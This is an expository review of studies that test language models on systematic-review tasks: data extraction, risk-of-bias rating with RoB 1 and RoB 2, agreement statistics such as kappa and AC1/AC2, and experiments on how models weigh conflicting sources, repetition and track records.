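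The items that are difficult to extract vary between fields. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a case study in health economics and outcomes research, reports that AI-assisted extraction was right for 72.9% of items on average and wrong for 25.4% of the cost items. No study had a fully correct extraction.

A model can get most entries right and still make at least one mistake in many studies. Sollini and colleagues' table had 11 entries for each of 18 studies. In its better round, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 92.4% of the entries right but only 9 of the 18 studies completely right. This is roughly what random errors would produce, since 0.924¹¹ is 0.42, or between seven and eight of the 18 studies. A reviewer would have to check the whole table to find the half of the studies that contain errors.

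### When people check a model's extraction

Many teams will have a model do the first extraction and a person correct it. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in six ongoing reviews. One group extracted data in the usual way, without a model. In the other, Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. The researchers used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old models now. The reviews yielded 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

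The AI-assisted extractions were 91.0% accurate and the human-only ones 89.0%. Errors serious enough to lead to a wrong conclusion made up 2.5% of items with AI and 2.7% without it. Gartlehner's slides break the errors down by type:

| Error that remained at the end | AI-assisted | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
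| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Fabricated data was the only type of error that was more common with the model, at rates corresponding to about 75 items, against 47 in the human-only group. A person had supposedly checked the model's output against the paper, and a made-up number should be one of the easier mistakes to catch, since it isn't in the paper. But the human-only group made this error too, so the excess due to the model is small.

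The two-point difference in accuracy may be less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but they are as narrow as if all 9,341 items were independent. Items from the same paper probably tend to be right or wrong together, especially when the same person extracted them, so the true uncertainty is larger. The safest reading is that the two methods were about equally accurate.

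To set the reference standard, adjudicators who did not know which method had produced which answer checked the publications only where the two groups differed, so a mistake made by both groups would have counted as correct. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the preprint of the study, calls this standard "enhanced human data extraction". It concludes that a language model "can improve accuracy", while the journal version says only that AI assistance may be a "viable, more efficient alternative".

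The two groups disagreed on 22.8% of the items (about 2,130), although each was right roughly nine times out of ten. So they mostly made different mistakes. A team that ran both methods and settled the disagreements could catch most of these mistakes, but it would lose the time the model was supposed to save.

AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, reducing the time from 125 minutes to 84. But in the review of nerve blocks for pain after chest surgery, the AI-assisted group took longer, with a median of 85 minutes against 60. The researchers also reported difficulty tracking time consistently.

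Gartlehner had earlier tested Claude without human checking on 10 open-access trials. It got 96.3% of 160 items right, a better score than a model and a person together got in the six real reviews. The reviews used newer versions of Claude, so the change of version can't explain the drop. More likely, the convenience sample of 10 trials was easier than the mix of papers in the reviews, which included non-randomised studies. A team that has seen only a developer's score on selected papers can therefore expect a worse result on its own papers.

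Two smaller studies also found that AI assistance saved time. In one of them, *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers had the output of LEADS, a model for medical literature, for half of their extraction tasks. Their accuracy was 0.85 with the model and 0.80 without it, and the average task took 83 seconds instead of 114. They found the output imperfect but useful for locating the right part of the paper. With only two participants, the results could depend heavily on how those individuals worked.

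In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, a custom GPT agreed with human extraction on 91.5% of items in one review and 89.3% in another. Extraction took less than 14 minutes per study including human review, 22 minutes faster than a person working alone. The model ran for only 26.6 seconds of that time and the human check took almost all the rest, so a team could save little more time without shortening the check.

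### Wrong suggestions

These studies score the finished extraction, so they don't show what a reviewer does when the model is wrong. The score combines the model's errors that the reviewer corrected, those she missed and any new ones she introduced. Researchers could separate these by deliberately giving reviewers wrong suggestions, but no such trial with systematic reviewers seems to exist.

The nearest evidence comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8%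 when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures do not apply directly to data extraction, because a reviewer who doubts a number can check it in the paper, whereas a mammogram does not show its correct rating. The risk of accepting a wrong suggestion is probably greater when a model gives a plausible reason for excluding a borderline study, because the reviewer then has to weigh an argument. However, 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is a high error rate, and reviewers who see fewer errors may be less prepared for them.

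Results for newer models are also scarce, and the most recent models with scores in the comparisons above date from the first half of 2025. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. One team will work without a model, extracting and verifying data from 100 trials in children, while the other will verify Claude's extractions. The researchers will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month, and ask Claude to find its own errors. The self-check could show whether a second pass by the same model can replace any of the human checking. But the researchers do not plan to recheck items on which the two teams agree, so mistakes that the teams share will again go uncounted.

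### Where the answer is fixed, and where it isn't

Copying a trial's sample size or dropout count is verification, and so is excluding a study of mice from a review of adults. The otto-SR scores and the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues suggest that models can already do much of this work about as well as people, and perhaps better, if someone looks for omissions and checks the outcome figures.

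But people had made many decisions before these tests began. Gartlehner advises teams to define every data item for the model in advance. For example, he defines "mean age" as the average in years with its standard deviation, to one decimal place, overall and for each treatment group. A user who types one sentence into a research tool hasn't given it these instructions, so she can infer little from an extraction accuracy of 93% about whether the tool chose the right figure.

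The scores also cover only the steps after someone has framed the question and, in otto-SR's case, run the search. A model could screen perfectly for studies of blood pressure when the review should have been about strokes, and its sensitivity score would not reveal the mistake.

Eligibility is harder to classify because most decisions are easy but the rest depend on interpretation. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, a test of an older screening program, argues that decisions on abstracts are an inadequate reference standard because screening teams can differ substantially. It instead used the studies in the finished review, which also reflect discussion within the review team, the reference lists of other reviews and comments from peer reviewers. This is a better standard, but it still records one team's judgement.

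Suppose the protocol asks for trials in adults with high blood pressure, and one trial recruited patients aged 16 and over, nine in ten of whom were adults. One team might include the trial because most of its patients fit the protocol, while another might exclude it because it has no separate results for adults. A model that includes the trial would be marked correct if it were scored against the first team's review, but wrong if it were scored against the second's.

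## Judging risk of bias

Competent review teams often disagree about how far to trust the same trial. Cochrane has published two tools to make ratings of risk of bias more consistent. The older one, RoB 1, dates from 2011. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) lists its seven headings: random sequence generation, allocation concealment, blinding of patients and staff, blinding of the people who assess outcomes, incomplete data, selective reporting, and other bias. A reviewer rates the risk under each heading as low, unclear or high.

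RoB 2 followed in 2019. It divides the task into 22 signalling questions in five domains. Trained reviewers need more than 30 minutes per trial, according to *ROBoto2* (2025), which describes software to help them.

| RoB 2 domain | How it could distort a blood pressure trial |
|---|---|
| Randomisation process | A doctor sees that the next patient will get the placebo and holds back someone very ill |
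| Deviations from intended interventions | Doctors guess who is on the placebo and give those patients another drug |
| Missing outcome data | Patients whose blood pressure stays high drop out of the drug group |
| Measurement of the outcome | A nurse who knows who got the drug rounds those patients' readings down |
| Selection of the reported result | The investigators measure at six and twelve weeks and publish the better result |

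The reviewer answers each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A flowchart converts the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" for the domain. A trial is rated low risk overall only if every domain is low risk, and a single high-risk domain makes the trial high risk. Reviewers may also rate a trial as high risk because several domains raise some concerns, but there is no fixed number of domains that requires this rating.

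### How two careful reviewers can differ

Suppose the paper on a blood pressure trial contains the words "we used centralised randomisation", with no further detail, and the two groups looked similar at the start. Reviewers using RoB 2 have to judge whether the investigators concealed each assignment until they had enrolled the patient. One reviewer reasons that centralised randomisation normally means phoning an outside office, which reveals the assignment only after enrolment. She answers "probably yes", and the flowchart leads to a rating of "low risk". Another has seen trials in which a central office drew up the list and posted it to the clinics, where staff could read ahead. He answers "no information", and the flowchart leads to "some concerns".

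Both reviewers have read the paper correctly but disagree about how much to infer from a common phrase, and RoB 2 leaves that decision to them. If the other four domains are rated low risk, the reviewers' answers determine whether the whole trial counts as low risk, which may affect its GRADE rating.

For *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini-high apply RoB 2 twice to each of 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews. When a paper lacked explicit terms such as "allocation concealment", the model tended to give the stricter rating of "some concerns", while the Cochrane reviewers inferred low risk from phrases such as "centralized randomization".

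Lai and colleagues sorted all 74 differences between the model and the Cochrane reviewers by cause. In 19 cases the two had taken different facts from the paper, and in the other 55 they had judged the same facts differently. A high score for data extraction is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will rate bias.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Raw agreement can mislead when most ratings fall in one category. The model in Lai and colleagues' study matched 73.1% of the Cochrane domain ratings in the first round and 75.9% in the second. But the Cochrane reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains low, so rating every domain low would have matched 78.6%.

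Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance agreement. Suppose two raters assess 100 trials:

| | Second rater: low | Second rater: high |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: low | 82 | 8 |
| First rater: high | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 trials, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.84. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same totals but assigned the ratings at random. Each rater calls 90 trials low and 10 high, so Pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11.

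Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, Pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of trials that the raters rate as low risk. Here π is 0.9 and Pₑ is 0.18, so AC1 = 0.66 / 0.82 = 0.80. By the usual labels, agreement in the same table is "substantial" on AC1 but "slight" on the other measure.

The low kappa in this table reflects a real problem, although kappa is often criticised for giving low values when one category dominates. The raters flagged 18 trials between them and agreed on only two, when chance alone would have produced one. The 84% agreement is useful for estimating how many ratings would change with a different rater, but the agreement on two out of 18 flagged trials is more relevant to a team that needs to find the bad ones.

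AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) used four ordered categories in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, counting a difference of one step as about 0.83 of an agreement and a difference of two steps as 0.50.

### Models against published ratings

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared four models with published human ratings of 200 trials. Half of the trials came from Cochrane reviews that used RoB 1, and half came from meta-analyses in leading medical journals that used RoB 2. The researchers ran the models between March and May 2025.

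| Model | κ on RoB 1 | κ on RoB 2 | AC2 on RoB 2 | High-risk trials found with RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 50% |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 5% |

As the last two columns show, Gemini had the highest AC2 of the four models on RoB 2 but found only one in twenty of the trials that people had rated as high risk of bias. A team that chose its model by AC2 would have picked the worst one for finding seriously flawed trials.

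All four models gave harsher ratings overall than the published ones. Most rated the majority of trials as "some concerns" or "high risk". When a model rated a trial as high risk on RoB 2, the published rating was also high only 31–50% of the time.

Part of the trouble was missing information. A reviewer compares the paper with the trial's protocol to judge whether investigators picked which result to report, but the models failed to retrieve publicly available protocols even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. Nyrhi and colleagues used the ordinary chat interfaces with no extra features switched on, so the models may not have been able to search the web.

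The researchers then replaced the models' ratings for selective reporting with the published ones wherever a protocol was missing. Agreement in that domain rose as high as κ = 0.96, as expected, because copied ratings always agree. Overall agreement, however, barely changed for o3 (from 0.06 to 0.05) and rose only from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek, so the models must have been stricter than the published reviewers in other domains too.

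Models can also be too lenient. Rose and colleagues gave GPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials, each from a different Cochrane review, and asked it to apply RoB 1. Of the 53 trials that people had rated as high risk, the model rated 12 as low. It never gave a high rating to a trial that people had rated low. This may be because a methods section doesn't show how many patients later dropped out or which results were never reported.

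Rose and colleagues' model matched 50.7% of the overall ratings (κ = 0.22) and 78.7% of the ratings for randomisation (κ = 0.54). They suggest that randomisation is easier to assess objectively than the other domains. A forum post, HIFA's *Peer reviewers using AI to conduct instant 'peer review'* (2026), quotes a similar conclusion from Lettner and colleagues, who found AI reliable for objective components but limited on "context-dependent judgements". But Lai and colleagues' model did worst on randomisation, with 62.1% agreement. Agreement probably depends less on a question's domain than on whether the paper being assessed answers it outright.

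### People against people

Human reviewers don't usually agree with each other about risk of bias, so a low score against published ratings isn't damning. When Minozzi and colleagues tested RoB 2 with experienced reviewers in 2020, the kappa for the overall rating was 0.16. Agreement was worst for deviations from intended interventions, at 0.04. Sahu's 2026 letter to a journal, *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, also cites a study by Armijo-Olivo and colleagues in which Cochrane reviewers and outside reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.02.

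The letter responds to a test of Claude 2, a model now long out of date. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's RoB 2 ratings of 100 trials with Cochrane's and found a kappa of 0.22. Sahu objects that nobody can tell whether such a figure reflects a poor model or a noisy reference standard, one whose ratings would often change if other competent people made them.

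Comparing a model's kappa in one study with people's kappa in another is risky, because kappa depends on the mix of trials. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using three sets of RoB 2 ratings for the same 50 trials: one from the original reviews, one from a new panel of three people who had not seen the first set, and one from ChatGPT o3.

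| Pair | Same overall rating | Weighted κ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors and new panel | 54% | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| o3 and new panel | 46% | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| o3 and original authors | 36% | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.30) |

The two groups of people agreed with each other more than either agreed with the model, but the intervals overlap widely and 50 trials are too few to confirm the difference. Even panel members agreed with each other on the overall rating only 70% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

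The original authors rated 6 trials as high risk, the panel 11 and o3 17. Because the panel was also significantly stricter than the original authors, the gap between o3 and the original authors doesn't by itself show that o3 was too strict. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that review authors may have an incentive to rate trials leniently, because this makes their conclusions look stronger.

o3 looks worse in a trial-by-trial comparison than in those totals. Of the 11 trials the panel rated high-risk, o3 and the original authors each rated five high. But o3 also rated 12 other trials high, while the original authors rated only one other high. If the panel was right, these additional ratings were false alarms.

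Reviewers can agree more if they settle their rules first. Vidor and colleagues report a later study in which Minozzi and colleagues gave reviewers a document on how to apply RoB 2 to their review. Kappa for the overall rating rose from −0.15 before the document to 0.42 for the last 11 trials. The document presumably turned some judgements into verification, in Frederickson's sense, by setting out how to treat phrases like "centralised randomisation".

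A simpler tool may help too. Vidor and colleagues tested ROBUST-RCT, which has six core items, on nine trials. Three medical students reached a kappa of 0.49 before discussion. Four models reached AC2 values of 0.46 to 0.69 against the students' agreed ratings, but these can't be compared with the students' kappa. Vidor and colleagues add that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better detection of bias. Reviewers who checked only whether the word "concealed" appeared in a paper would agree almost perfectly but miss a lot of bias.

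### Why otto-SR scored 0.98

Against this background, otto-SR's developers report a surprisingly high score for RoB 2. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a test on 345 studies from 12 reviews, in which the AC2 was 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for a scale used for non-randomised studies and 0.74 for a tool used for studies of diagnostic tests. An AC2 of 0.98 requires at least 98% agreement, with partial credit for near misses, whatever the level of chance agreement.

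The choice of statistic alone cannot explain the gap, because Nyrhi and colleagues also calculated AC2 and got 0.17 to 0.45. Which ratings go into the calculation may also matter. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, AC2 between pairs of raters was 0.56 to 0.87 for the separate domains but 0.15 to 0.46 for the overall rating. The otto-SR abstract gives one figure for RoB 2 without specifying whether it covers the domains or the overall rating.

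The choice of trials could matter just as much. Suppose people rate 98 of 100 trials low risk and a model rates all 100 low risk. The model has learned nothing about bias, and its kappa is 0, but its AC1 is 0.98. The developers would need to publish the number of trials in each category to rule this out.

The models are less likely to explain the difference. otto-SR extracts data with o3-mini-high, which Lai and colleagues tested on RoB 2 with modest results. If otto-SR also uses o3-mini-high to rate bias, the difference must have another cause.

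Better prompts might account for some of it. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to judge strictly on reported information, and they suspect that this discouraged it from looking up trial registers, even though it could browse the web. Nyrhi and colleagues adapted their prompt from the same earlier study as Gandhi and colleagues did, so their findings that the models were too strict are not fully independent. But good prompts are hard to find by trial and error. Lai and colleagues refined theirs on three pilot trials until the model consistently matched the experts, but agreement fell to about 75% on the other 29 trials.

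The reference standard is probably the most important difference. Nyrhi and colleagues used the published ratings unchanged, while otto-SR's developers had blinded reviewers adjudicate them. If a model matches 60 of 100 published ratings, and adjudicators who examine the other 40 prefer the model's rating in 38, its score rises from 60% to 98%. Some of those 38 published ratings may be mistakes. In other cases, both ratings may have been defensible, as with "centralised randomisation", and adjudicators who rated all 100 trials afresh might have chosen differently.

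Published ratings are so noisy that even an excellent rater could not match 98% of them, unless nearly all the trials had the same rating. The 0.98 must therefore be due in large part to the adjudication or to a very uniform set of trials. The most useful missing figure is the original authors' agreement with the adjudicated standard. If they also scored 0.98, the task was easy, and if they scored 0.40, otto-SR may be better than people. But the developers compared otto-SR directly with human researchers only for screening and extraction.

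### Are models no worse than people?

Models may not yet rate bias as well as people do, even though Nyrhi and colleagues' kappas of 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2 are close to Minozzi and colleagues' 0.16 and the confidence intervals overlap. The 0.16 measures agreement between individual reviewers, while the models were compared with published ratings. Published ratings usually result from discussion between at least two people, so they should be less noisy and easier for a good rater to match.

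A more sceptical reading is that agreement with a noisy standard can't show who is right. Suppose that 20 of 100 trials are seriously flawed, and the published ratings flag 10 of them along with 8 of the 80 sound trials. Three raters compared with this standard would score as follows:

| Rater | Flawed trials found | Sound trials flagged | κ against published ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 0.42 |
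| Makes as many mistakes as the published reviewers, independently of theirs | 10 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Finds fewer flaws, but all of them also in the published ratings, and shares half of the false alarms | 8 | 8 | 0.65 |

The rater in the last row is the worst of the three at finding flaws but has the highest score. A model could easily get this result if it had learned reviewers' habits or seen the published reviews in its training data. Nyrhi et al. and Rose et al. both say they cannot rule out the second possibility.

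The standard can also contain mundane errors. Lai and colleagues found an apparent typing error in Cochrane's ratings of one trial. When they corrected it, the model's accuracy on deviations from intended interventions rose in the first round but fell in the second, where the model's rating had happened to match the error.

These scores still have some value. In the example, two equally fallible reviewers have a kappa of 0.17, close to what Minozzi and colleagues found, and a perfect rater would score 0.42. The confidence intervals for all four models on RoB 2 fall below 0.42. So if the published ratings are about as good as the example assumes, those models were far from perfect. The scores are too imprecise to show whether the models were slightly better or slightly worse than a typical reviewer.

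Newer models may do better. Even the validation studies published in 2026 tested models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. But the ratings used to score newer models would still be noisy.

### Using a model as the second rater

Several of these research teams suggest using a model as one of two raters, with a person settling the disagreements. Rose and colleagues estimate how much work this would save. If two people rate every trial and agree on 81%, a third person settles the other 19%, for an average of 2.19 human assessments per trial. With one person and a model that agree on 51%, the average is 1.49.

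This calculation doesn't measure quality. A model that assigned ratings at random would agree with people on 37.1% of the trials in Rose and colleagues' sample, and the total would still be only 1.63. The saving comes almost entirely from removing a person. Also, when the remaining person and the model agree, nobody discusses the rating, so any mistake they share goes into the review.

The arrangement works better if neither rater influences the other. In a protocol from Glasgow, people appraise the studies first, and the model is not given their ratings. This order protects people from wrong suggestions like those that misled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, and it makes the model's agreement with them more informative. It takes more work than checking a model's draft, because people still do the full appraisal. Someone also has to decide which rating is right when the two disagree.

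### A test that could show who is right

A better test would give people and the model the same evidence, including the protocol, the register entry and any supplements, as Sahu recommends. At least three people and the model would each rate every trial independently. Researchers could then check whether the model agrees with each person as closely as the people agree with one another, although this would not show whether any of the ratings were correct.

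To check whether raters judge risk of bias correctly, researchers need facts that the raters don't have. They could ask investigators what "centralised randomisation" involved in their trial, then count how often each rater guessed correctly. For missing data, death registers could show what happened to some of the patients who dropped out. Researchers could also plant flaws, for example by changing a description of sealed envelopes into one of an open list, and see whose ratings changed. Planted flaws would be easy to score but probably too obvious to show how well raters judge difficult cases.

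The size of the treatment effects offers another check on a model's flags. Rose and colleagues cite evidence that trials with inadequate randomisation tend to exaggerate effects. If trials flagged only by the model showed larger effects than unflagged trials in the same meta-analyses, the model would probably be detecting something that people missed. If the effects were the same size, its extra flags would look more like false alarms. The comparison would need many meta-analyses, because effects also differ between trials for reasons unrelated to bias.

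## How language models judge and use source quality

The reference standards for risk-of-bias ratings are noisy, which makes it hard to tell whether a model or a person judged a trial better. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only one feature of a source and checking whether the model's answer changes. The results show which features affect the model's answers, but not whether those features should affect them.

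### Web pages that disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, did this with web pages. The models they tested, which included GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2, are long out of date. For their dataset, ConflictingQA, they had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the most relevant passage from each.

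A model read one passage arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no", and had to answer using only those two. A passage's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it. For example, if a passage was paired with eight opposing passages, once in each order, and the model's answer agreed with it in 12 of the 16 comparisons, its win rate would be 75%.

The researchers then edited the passages, mostly using Claude Instant. Some edits changed the style by adding scientific references or contact details, or by making the text more neutral, confident or technical. Others made the passage look more relevant, for example by adding a first line to say that the text was about the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the relevance edits raised the win rate substantially, while the style edits mostly made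 no difference or lowered it.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models relied too much on relevance and ignored features that people find important. The claim about relevance is well supported, since a line announcing the topic adds no evidence. The claim about ignored features is weaker, because Claude Instant added references without adding any findings, and a careful reader who looked them up would have had no reason to trust the passage more. The comparison with people also comes from earlier studies of how people judge websites, since nobody gave people the same task.

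The models also had less information than a person browsing the web, because the researchers left out each page's address and publication date. In one example, a passage describes threats to the Florida panther and another reports that its numbers are recovering. A reader who knew when each was written could probably explain the conflict.

Relying on relevance could do more harm in a research pipeline than in this test. A search engine has already ranked pages partly by relevance, so a page written to match common searches benefits twice. This may partly explain why Anthropic's early agents chose content farms over better sources.

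### Who the information comes from

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the information that Wan and colleagues had left out. They took descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things, and changed one fact at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Both versions were plausible, and no model could have learned the right answer in training. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account. They then tested 13 open-weight (freely downloadable) models, all from early 2025 or before.

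A model may favour one table for reasons unrelated to its source. The researchers therefore measured how much the answer changed when they named the sources:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

where SP is the source preference and P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A. Suppose a model gives one date of birth a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.70 when that date comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media account, SP is 0.18, or 18 percentage points in the registry's favour. The researchers averaged this over all the pairs, with the tables in both orders.

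All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information labelled as having no source. Overall, they ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the models favoured both governments and newspapers over both individuals and social media accounts. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had more influence. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference, although earlier studies found that people find men and those with academic titles more credible.

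Asking a model which source is more credible is an unreliable way to predict which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues made 195 comparisons between models' direct answers and their behaviour. In 139, the direct answer showed the same preference as the behaviour but more strongly, while in 38 it showed the opposite preference. Wan and colleagues had earlier found that older models' credibility ratings for passages had little to do with how often the models followed those passages.

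Most models also chose an answer when they had no good reason to. In one version of the test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". When neither table had a source, nothing in the input could settle the question, but seven of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 3%. This would be a serious fault in evidence synthesis, where the right conclusion is often that the evidence is too weak.

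### When a weak source is repeated

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media accounts and repeated the accounts' version in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in source preference | Which source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| The same table printed once, with both accounts named above it | 6.2 points | Government |
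| One account, with the table printed twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The first two rows contain the same information, namely that two accounts agree. The weight two accounts deserve against a government agency shouldn't depend on whether the table appears once or twice. The third row adds no new source, but it changed the models' preferences almost as much as the first. Ten web articles repeating one press release, the problem described earlier, would easily mislead a model like this.

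An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the test, to imitate the original. When neither table was repeated, the copy learned to give the original's answer. When one table appeared twice, it learned to give the answer that the original had given without the repetition. The training minimised

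L = 0.2 × D(no repetition) + 0.8 × D(repetition),

where D measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's answers without repetition.

The researchers combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility, and tested the result on kinds of source they had not used in training. In a test that set a repeated, unsourced table against one from a government agency, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

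This experiment used one small model and exact copies, which ordinary software could have removed first. On the web, copies are usually reworded, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether their remedy works in more realistic settings. A pipeline also needs a model that discounts copies but still gives weight to independent agreement. The training rewarded the model for ignoring repetition, but not for recognising when two sources had reported the same thing independently.

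### Knowing which source is better

In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested whether a model can identify the better source and whether it relies on that source. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and gave them to 13 models, including recent commercial ones.

One scenario concerns the location of a reference binder at 14:00. A trusted record states where it was at 10:00. One source then reports that it was in the upper cabinet at 12:00, and another reports that it was in the lower one. Both reports rest on incomplete evidence, such as a photograph that shows only part of an identifying tag. The model also reads that the first source was right in 7 of 8 earlier checked cases, and the second in 4 of 8.

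The researchers put two questions to the model in separate conversations: which source has the better record, and which cabinet does the evidence support? They then swapped the track records, left everything else unchanged, and asked again. The effect of the swap is

Δ = P(lower | second source has the better record) − P(lower | first source has the better record).

A model that always follows the source with the better record scores 100 points, while one that chooses the same cabinet both times scores 0. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns are in percentage points.

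| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
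| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

All seven models could almost always identify the source with the better track record, but they differed greatly in how much that record affected their choice. Testing only whether models could compare track records would have shown no real difference between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol.

The scores for identifying the better record may also be slightly inflated. When both sources had been right in 7 of 8 cases, Qwen3.5-27B never recognised that their records were equal, GPT-5.4 did so only 4.3% of the time, and GPT-6 Sol did so 99% of the time.

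Some of the differences in the table may come from the models' settings. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for the open models but used the providers' default settings for the commercial ones. That difference in settings can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, both from OpenAI, unless their defaults also differ.

### What the right answer would be

It is tempting to read a score of 100 as good judgement and a score of 0 as bad. But Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for the swap test, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the trusted record puts the binder in the upper cabinet at 10:00, and let m be the chance that somebody moved it to the lower one by 12:00. A source that is right half the time between two options is no better than a coin toss, so its report can be ignored. A source that is right 7 times out of 8 multiplies the odds of what it reports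 by 7. When the better source reports the lower cabinet, the odds of lower against upper are therefore

7 × m / (1 − m).

These odds favour the lower cabinet only if m is greater than 1/8. A model should follow the better source if it assumes binders often move, which would score 100, and stay with the trusted record if it assumes they rarely move, which would score 0. Staying with the record is easier to defend because the evidence is incomplete and the report might be about a different binder.

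A similar calculation applies to independent evidence. To test this, the researchers gave two sources equal track records and varied whether their reports came from separate observations or the same one. If both sources are right half the time, a second observation adds nothing. If both are right 7 times out of 8, one observation multiplies the odds by 7 and two independent ones multiply them by 49. But the second observation changes the choice of cabinet only if m is between 1/50 and 1/8, because one such report is enough above that range and two are too few below it.

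GPT-6 Sol's score of 0.7 for independence is therefore not necessarily a failure. In these scenarios, its choice depended almost entirely on the sources' track records, which changed it by 94.3 points. This is consistent with an assumption that things often move. In another comparison, where two people passed on either one observation or two separate ones, independence changed its choice by 42.3 points. Independence can therefore affect GPT-6 Sol's choices, but how much depends on the situation.

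GPT-5.4 scored better, at 70.2, but it responded to independence almost as strongly when both sources were right only half the time. In those cases, it gave a lot of weight to agreement that was due to chance.

Text order is easier to judge because it should have no effect if the times of the events are clear. Qwen3.5-27B was 43.7 points more likely to choose a location when the reports supporting it came last. This could easily distort a pipeline's report, since the order of the model's sources may depend on which search finished first.

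### Changing how a model weighs evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change how three Qwen models used the sources, without giving them new evidence. In one condition, they restated the relevant facts just before the question. In another, they arranged the same facts in a structured record of the evidence. In a third, they added to that record the general principle that the model should consider each source's track record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. Under this principle, the model also should not treat repeated reports as independent or base its answer on the order of the text.

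| Effect of swapping track records, in points | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts arranged in a record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
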